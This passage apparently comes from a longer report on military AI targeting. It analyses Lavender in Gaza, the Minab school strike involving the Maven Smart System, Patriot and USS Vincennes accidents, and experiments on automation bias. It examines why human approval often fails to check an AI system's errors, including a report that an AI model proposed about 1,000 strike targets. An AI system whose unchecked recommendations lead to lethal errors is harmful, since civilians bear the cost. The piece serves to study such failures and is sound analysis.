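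This 10 per cent error rate is the share of listed people who didn't belong on the list, whereas the 1 per cent in the earlier example was the share of innocent people the software flagged, so the two can't be compared. Lavender reportedly covered most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 false positives would be about 0.16 per cent of the people who weren't militants. The list could be 90 per cent right because at least one in 70 residents was a militant, which is a high base rate. If an army ran equally good software on a population of the same size with a tenth as many militants, it would flag about 3,300 militants and more than 3,700 other people, so over half the list would be wrong.

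The error rate in Gaza may also have been above 10 per cent. The officers said the size of the list kept changing with the cut-off score staff chose. A lower cut-off usually adds more doubtful names. The training data reportedly included civil defence workers, which would train the software to classify similar people as militants. Phones also change hands, so a man who had bought a militant's old handset could be scored as if he were the militant.

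According to the officers, the human check often took about 20 seconds and consisted of confirming that the target was a man. This removed any women from the list, but it did not catch the most likely mistakes, because a male policeman or a man who had bought a second-hand phone would pass.

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military rejected much of this account. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the database as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said its rules require analysts to make "independent examinations" of each target. If analysts always did so, far fewer than 10 per cent of the people attacked would be targeted by mistake.

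Both accounts may be accurate, because the military was mainly describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did under pressure. Outsiders can't check this without the lists and the review records, which Israel has not published. They also can't tell how many of the wrongly listed people Israel attacked, so the figure of 3,700 doesn't show how many died.

### The school in Minab

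Software can also pass on a mistake about a place. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in October, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and other news organisations.

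The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, less than 100 yards from a naval installation the Guards still used. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separating the school from the installation appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own entrance, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above, but American intelligence continued to classify the site as military.

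One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry, and the imagery planners used was reportedly seven years old.

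### The Maven Smart System

Planners for the Iran campaign used the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. Google was the project's first big technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the platform as a single display that combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text. Planners can then set up a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

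The US military relies heavily on Maven. In February 2024, after American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, acknowledged that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, says this was the first time the US military had acknowledged such use in particular strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons in the Iran campaign. Anthropic's Claude model was running inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to press reports cited by The Decoder.

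American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, so staff had to assess and approve these targets within days. The school still went through several layers of review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout.

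Many layers of review could fail together if they relied on the same information. If each of five reviews independently caught half of all wrong entries, only about 3 per cent of the errors would get through all five. If all five relied on the same database entry and the same old pictures, about half could get through. Legal review would not necessarily catch the error either, because a lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval base is a lawful target without establishing that the building is a naval base.

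### Whether anyone had reason to doubt the target

Sources disagree about how visible the problem was to the people reviewing the target. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old satellite pictures with new ones, and it isn't clear that anyone asked for such a comparison. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relates that three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", people had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. These sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts of this kind.

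If CNN's sources are right, the error was much easier to prevent than it otherwise appears, because staff could have caught it by acting on a warning that the information was old, even if they didn't know about the 2019 note. American doctrine also offers an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Centcom used it.

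The Pentagon had also cut the staff most likely to ask whether a site was civilian. Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from 10 people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the Minab site before the strike. ProPublica reports that the department had opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, then dissolved the mission as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority.

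If comparing an old image of a target with a new one takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or five ten-hour days for a team of ten and fifty for one person. The larger team could plausibly have checked most of the list in the time available, and could have started with sites near homes and schools. It might still have missed this site, especially if it had received the same old images. But its job was to look for civilians, so it would have been more likely than a targeting officer to ask for new images.

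### Palantir's denial and the software's role

Pentagon investigators reportedly found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as Hindustan Times reports, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

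If both positions are accurate, there was a dangerous gap, because some staff were leaving a check to the software while its maker regarded that check as the military's job. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people might have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it isn't an admission of fault.

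The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further, arguing that platforms of this kind already let planners choose their datasets, see how recent the data is and prompt extra verification, so using old data would be a failure to configure the system properly. This fits with what CNN's sources said about alerts. If the paper is right, most of the blame would fall on whoever set up and used the platform, unless the settings were confusing or hard to find.

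Lawmakers have asked whether software chose the school, but no public evidence shows that it did. The available reporting establishes only that AI was part of a larger human process. Maven or Claude may have proposed the site, or the software may only have moved it up a target list it had been on for years. A planner may also have picked the site and used Maven only to organise the attack. In all of these cases, the entry described a military site, which is what the commanders wanted to hit.

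The difference still matters for preventing another such strike. If the software searched through thousands of old entries and proposed ones that no planner would have considered, it increased the number of bad entries that could lead to attacks. If planners already had the site on their list, the software mainly sped up the process. Lawfare argues that AI can produce bad results from bad data at unprecedented speed and scale, which is true in either case. Semafor's sources, who blame people and not AI, are probably right about the origin of the error, but the software may still have made it easier to miss.

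The United States has made a very similar mistake without AI. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency. Reviewers checked the location against databases that still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. That mistake involved one target, but if one entry in 500 is badly out of date, a list of 1,000 will contain two such entries on average.

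Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely fill its posts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. These findings are consistent with an unintended failure, because an attack can be unlawful through lack of care even if nobody meant to hit a school.

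The official findings may eventually change parts of this account. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible. In July, Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week. By October, officials were saying that the full investigation had been nearly complete for months, while advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would try to force the report's release, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has published it since.

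### A correct detection at Barisha

The software's detection seems to have been correct in a 2019 strike in Syria. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha, and most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi (2026) in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which draws on Katrina Manson's book.

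A 35-year-old man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press, about 300 metres from the raid, when helicopters hit their vehicle. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR investigated.

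If Barakat's account is true and Maven detected his vehicle, the software recognized it correctly. The mistake was to infer that the vehicle was a threat. To judge that, the commander needed information that a vehicle detector can't provide, such as who was inside and where they were going. The observers hadn't been watching the vehicle, so they had no history of its movements to compare with the alert. Software that finds more objects may therefore create more occasions for this kind of mistake, even as its recognition improves.

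The alert could also help protect the soldiers. A vehicle full of armed men approaching a raid is a serious danger, and a commander who ignores an alert may lose people. The case shows how a correct detection can contribute to civilian deaths, but nobody has published enough about the commander's decision to show how much the alert influenced it.

### More strikes and more deaths in Somalia

Single cases can't show whether Maven made attacks more or less harmful overall. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars tried to answer that question by comparing alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results.

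| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that estimate, 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and 19 came from strikes becoming deadlier.

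The change in how often strikes harmed civilians is weaker evidence than it seems because the numbers are small. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in 7) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in 5). A difference of that size would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

A policy change in the same year is a strong rival explanation. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that the government also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes would likely produce more strikes, and more civilian deaths per strike, with or without AI.

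The timing supports this explanation. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) cites Amnesty International figures that date the start of the surge to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. American forces carried out 34 strikes in the rest of that year, or about 3.8 a month. In 2018, with the same loose rules and Maven available, they carried out 47, or about 3.9 a month. The pace jumped in early 2019, to 24 strikes in two months, but Maven had been available for over a year by then.

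Amnesty also linked the wider mandate to the deaths of three civilian men on 12 November 2017, a few weeks before Maven's arrival. The men had gone out to irrigate farmland, and one was a father of 13, according to The Intercept (2019). The US military's Africa Command disputed a former commander's account of the targeting standards but wouldn't say what they were. It said strikes had increased because Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering information that led to more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

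The early software may also have been too poor to have much effect. Developers had first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, yet special operators there reportedly disconnected the software for a time. Poor software could still do harm if used carelessly, and Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration with military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars.

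The figures give little reason to think that Maven caused the rise in deaths, and The Intercept doesn't claim to have shown this. It concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and that conclusion is well supported. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in wartime, but it gave no figures for Somalia, where Maven arrived before Google had left the project. A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same country and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so for now only the military could run that test.

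## Human supervisors who do not catch the error

In Gaza, at Minab and at Barisha, people approved the attacks, so somebody had a chance to stop each one. Armed forces often cite this human approval as the main reason to think their AI is safe. Whether the approval protects anyone depends on what the person giving it can see and do in the time available. The most detailed evidence comes from accidents with two air-defence systems much older than today's AI.

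### Approving and interrupting

Some weapons can't attack until a person approves, which engineers call having a "human in the loop". Others attack by themselves while a person watches and can stop them (a "human on the loop"). The difference matters most when the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or unsure. The first kind of weapon then doesn't fire, but the second does. Armed forces tend to accept the riskier second arrangement for missile defence, where waiting for a person may mean losing a ship.

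Even an operator with the final say may have little real control. *Who is controlling whom?*, a paper on AI in security, describes a drone that seems to be carrying a bomb towards a stadium. An AI system calculates where defenders could bring it down with the least harm to people below, and an operator confirms that site or vetoes it and picks another. But the system also produces the estimates of harm, so the operator has little basis for a veto.

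Either kind of supervisor needs four things to be a real check:

- time to examine the evidence and decide, and to get a stop order through before the weapon hits
- independent information, which would look different if the system were wrong
- training in the task itself and in the ways the system tends to fail
- authority to refuse without being punished for it

A supervisor who can only interrupt a system also has to notice the problem without being asked. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites John Hawley, who wrote in 2017 that humans are "very poor" at this sort of monitoring. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the US Army's studies of the Patriot accidents described below.

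### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system, which uses radar and computers to track many aircraft at once, had recorded the airliner climbing steadily since take-off, but the crew told the captain it was descending towards the ship.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the last few minutes from the ship's data tapes. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a civilian and military airport where Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. An operator picked up a brief identification signal that the crew associated with those F-14s, and he reported the airliner as one. The signal probably came from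 a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment didn't follow moving targets automatically and he had left it pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the boats and a jammed gun. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off. About 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending.

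| | Aegis data when the ship fired | The ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. He passed on the petty officer's reports without looking at it, and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". The captain was watching large screens that couldn't show altitude in real time. Navy medical experts thought stress had led the petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

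Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered any warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had also described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor in his first public account, and that the investigation found it was climbing inside the corridor.

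*The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, attributes more of the error to the computer. According to this account, the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about the old number, his crew answered that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet. The 1988 investigation doesn't give this explanation, and it ruled out one kind of mix-up between tracks. If the later account is right, a better design could have prevented the crew from reading data about the wrong aircraft.

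Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude and speed, and people had to work out what they meant. Crowe's review pointed out in 1988 that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. Some accounts nonetheless treat the accident as a simple case of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, states that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

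Another American warship, the USS Sides, had also tracked the airliner climbing. Its captain, Carlson, correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced Aegis system gave the crew a better picture than his own. The Aegis data also supported his conclusion.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the soldiers thought they were defending themselves. Later in the invasion, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

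The soldiers who hit the Tornado had very little information to check the classification against. Brookings, citing British and American inquiries, reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed.

These soldiers didn't prevent the attacks on the aircraft, but it isn't clear whether they approved them or failed to interrupt them. Brookings says the first crew acted on the system's recommendation, and cites a Center for Naval Analyses report that the second operator approved a recommendation "without independent scrutiny". But Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* says the first crew failed to override an automated decision in time. The Army then ordered its batteries out of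 automatic mode, but a unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on before the second accident.

The soldiers also faced a severe base-rate problem. In the first 30 days of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriots might have had to stop. If the software had detected all nine and mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, about eight of its 17 missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. This is only an illustration, because many of those sorties never went near a Patriot, but it suggests how a system that seems very accurate could still be dangerous to trust.

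Army rules now require crews to fire manually at aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, and usually leave ballistic and anti-radiation missiles to the automatic mode. This probably helps, but only if the system classifies the aircraft correctly. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so both would still fall under the automatic rule.

Telling crews to trust their machines more might have saved the airliner, because the altitude on the console was correct, but it would not have saved the Tornado. More distrust would have helped the Patriot soldiers only if they had something else to go on, and it could have led to deaths when a real missile arrived. Both crews needed a quick way to check one particular claim, such as "it is descending" or "it is a missile", against a second source.

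### Experiments on taking advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes, although the participants are rarely soldiers and the danger isn't real. Researchers can't work out this rate from accidents, because nobody investigates the mistakes that people catch.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised telling their own country's aircraft from an enemy's, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

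People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. But these figures count every switch, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the 16 per cent could reflect good judgement or a refusal to take good advice. That estimate is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

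The participants weren't good at the task, either. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have averaged 2.5, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table's last three rows cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

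| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but this is doubtful. The 516 cadet rounds are close to the total expected if every easy round with AI advice was counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). About half of those rounds would have had correct advice, so on Kahn and colleagues' interpretation the cadets rejected correct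 advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, most of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and it is generally sensible to listen more to a tested system. In this experiment, though, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

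Why the cadets did better is unclear. They answered three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training was the cause. They call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But cadets are students, and Kahn and colleagues recommend similar tests on sergeants and on mid- and late-career officers, who are closer to the people approving real strikes. The study also couldn't measure failure to act when a system gives no warning, which is the main danger for a supervisor who can only interrupt the system.

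Two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, produced a much more worrying result. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph came back without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

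| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online group changed about two-thirds of their answers. Most of their first answers had been right, so their final answers were less accurate than chance. Making the robot less humanlike barely helped. People still changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements when the robot was a plain machine that gave its opinions in a text box.

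The experiments show that people are a weak check on a machine when they have only a doubtful memory to set against its answer. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, and they couldn't look at the symbol again. Their average confidence was only about 55 per cent, so it wasn't absurd to defer to a machine that claimed it could process the images. Holbrook and colleagues also acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The results therefore don't show that soldiers would obey a random robot two-thirds of the time.

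### Does human control make military AI safe?

The argument that a human decision makes military AI safe relies on five premises:

1. The person has time to examine each attack.
2. The person has information that would reveal a mistake.
3. The person notices the mistake and acts on it, even if the system seems confident.
4. The person can refuse, and refusing stops the attack.
5. The person doesn't reject so many good recommendations that the check does more harm than good.

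Supervisors often have enough time to check planned strikes, for which staff may have days, but they can run short when the list of targets is long. An officer who has to approve 300 targets in a ten-hour shift gets two minutes for each. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. A commander could use the time this saves to check targets more carefully, or to attack more of them with far fewer people around to notice a mistake.

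At a congressional hearing on this problem on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon has said that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, but this doesn't address the witnesses' concern about attacks that people do approve.

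More review time doesn't always prevent errors. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong. They attribute the errors to the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, giving each operator ten more minutes would have changed little, because the operators were correctly applying a loose standard.

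The second premise is probably the weakest. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that designers can't rely on the human in the loop as much as they would like. In an example from Breaking Defense, a cybersecurity AI blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid. An official still decides whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado and the reviewers at Minab had a similar problem.

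The third premise can fail even when the information is available, as it did on the Vincennes. It may also get weaker as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its operator catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of its recommendations are uncaught errors. A better system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but its bored operator catches only 20 per cent of the errors, so 0.8 per cent are uncaught errors. The better system is still safer, but its operator contributes much less to that safety.

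Officers usually have the formal authority that the fourth premise requires, and the captain of the Vincennes used it when he held his fire at 20 miles. An army can weaken that authority through its procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior officers are at fault if they write standing orders that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The premise is false for an autonomous drone that has lost its radio link, because nobody can call it back.

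The fifth premise is easy to forget when discussing wrongful attacks. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and a cautious reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. The reviewer prevents 90 wrongful attacks but also blocks 180 justified ones. This could be an excellent trade for air strikes in a city, but it would be a terrible one for missile defence, where each blocked shot could mean the loss of a ship. The captain of the Vincennes knew that an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the USS Stark in the same waters a year earlier.

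Even if each of these premises holds most of the time, together they may give weak protection. If each of the first four holds in 80 per cent of the cases where the earlier ones hold, the person stops 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, of the system's mistakes, which is well worth having but far too few to call the system safe.

### Making the check stronger

People make fatal mistakes under pressure even without AI, which makes them an unreliable safeguard against its errors. Removing the software would not solve the problem either. The false report of a descending aircraft seems to have come from a frightened sailor, and the Department of Defense's investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's computers.

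Better displays are probably the cheapest improvement. After the Vincennes accident, Crowe recommended finding a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the captain's large screen, and separating crucial information from the rest. Such changes help when the system has the right information but people overlook it. They wouldn't have helped the Patriot crew much, because a clearer display would still have shown the wrong classification.

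The case for training is plausible but less certain. The cadets did better than the civilians, though the reason is unclear. But the crew of the Vincennes had trained with Aegis for a full year, including in simulated combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. They had never been in a real battle. Training that includes noise, exhaustion and planted system errors would come closer to what the crew faced.

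Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Such methods reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook's experiments had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first is likely to help much more when people can also look at the evidence again.

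A commander can sometimes gain time by putting a machine at risk instead of a person, which Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses calls "tactical patience." An unmanned aircraft that might be under threat can move closer to get a better look, and if the threat is real, the army loses only a drone. The Vincennes couldn't do this with hundreds of sailors on board.

A crew could also assign one officer to argue that the target is civilian and to look for evidence of it before the commander fires. This takes time, and a crew that hears the same objection every day may learn to ignore it, so the officer needs the power to demand a check. On the Vincennes, someone did suggest that the contact might be a commercial flight, and the crew could have checked its altitude by glancing at a console.

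## Failures that arise between systems and between states

Some accidents are hard to prevent even with an attentive crew, because they arise from interactions between parts that may each be working as designed. These parts can belong to a single weapon or to two armies watching each other.

### Complex interaction and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in technology that combines complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that seemingly unrelated parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and often can't see. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between the parts, so whatever happens to one directly affects the next, as UNIDIR explains. Either feature alone is much less dangerous. A university is complex, but if a lecturer falls ill there is time to rearrange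 the timetable. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can easily follow how it works.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells it and applies his theory to weapons. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion. Each fault was minor, and the staff could probably have handled any one of them alone.

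Scharre sees the same pattern in the Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003. In his account, electromagnetic interference, possibly from radars in an unusual arrangement, made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The operator switched the battery to "ready" as a precaution, but because it was in automatic mode, this was effectively an order to fire. The battery launched an interceptor at the false target and hit the jet, which may simply have been nearby. In other accounts, the software misidentified the jet as a missile. If Scharre's version is right, better recognition of aircraft wouldn't have prevented the accident.

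Friendly systems can also trigger attacks on each other. The day after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, though nobody died.

Scharre's main concern is how much damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it. Suppose a faulty update makes a weapon treat friendly lorries as enemy ones, and it attacks one lorry a minute. If a person must approve each attack and notices the problem after the first, the army loses one lorry. If the weapon attacks by itself and its supervisor needs five minutes to stop it, the army loses five. If 40 weapons have the same update, the army loses 200. Human approval didn't prevent the Patriot accidents, but Scharre argues that people kept them from becoming a much longer series.

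### Organisations with very few accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with hardly any serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied several of these "high-reliability organisations", among them air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier's deck is crowded with fuel, bombs and moving aircraft, and much of the crew is young and stays only a short time. The researchers credited the carriers' safety to constant rehearsal, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. Even a very junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

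This evidence is compatible with Perrow's theory, because accidents can be inevitable and still be rare. Suppose a badly run system has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and a well-run one has a 0.1 per cent chance. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second. Good organisation greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

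A low failure rate can also produce accidents quickly if a system has many chances to fail. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion of Iraq. With 3 million observations and a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error in each, the chance of at least one such error would be 95 per cent.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls, along with organisations that were reluctant to admit or learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war should have made this a good case for the high-reliability view.

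Military AI lacks some of the conditions that help aircraft carrier crews avoid accidents. A crew lands aircraft thousands of times and can study every near miss. Two enemies' autonomous systems may first interact during a crisis, and neither side will let the other study its software beforehand. Rivalry may also lead both sides to cut safety work.

But some military failures are much more ordinary. The Patriot's system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises before it failed in the Tornado accident, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Perrow's theory isn't needed to explain why ignoring a known fault is dangerous, and the practices of a well-run aircraft carrier would probably have helped.

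### How two working systems can escalate

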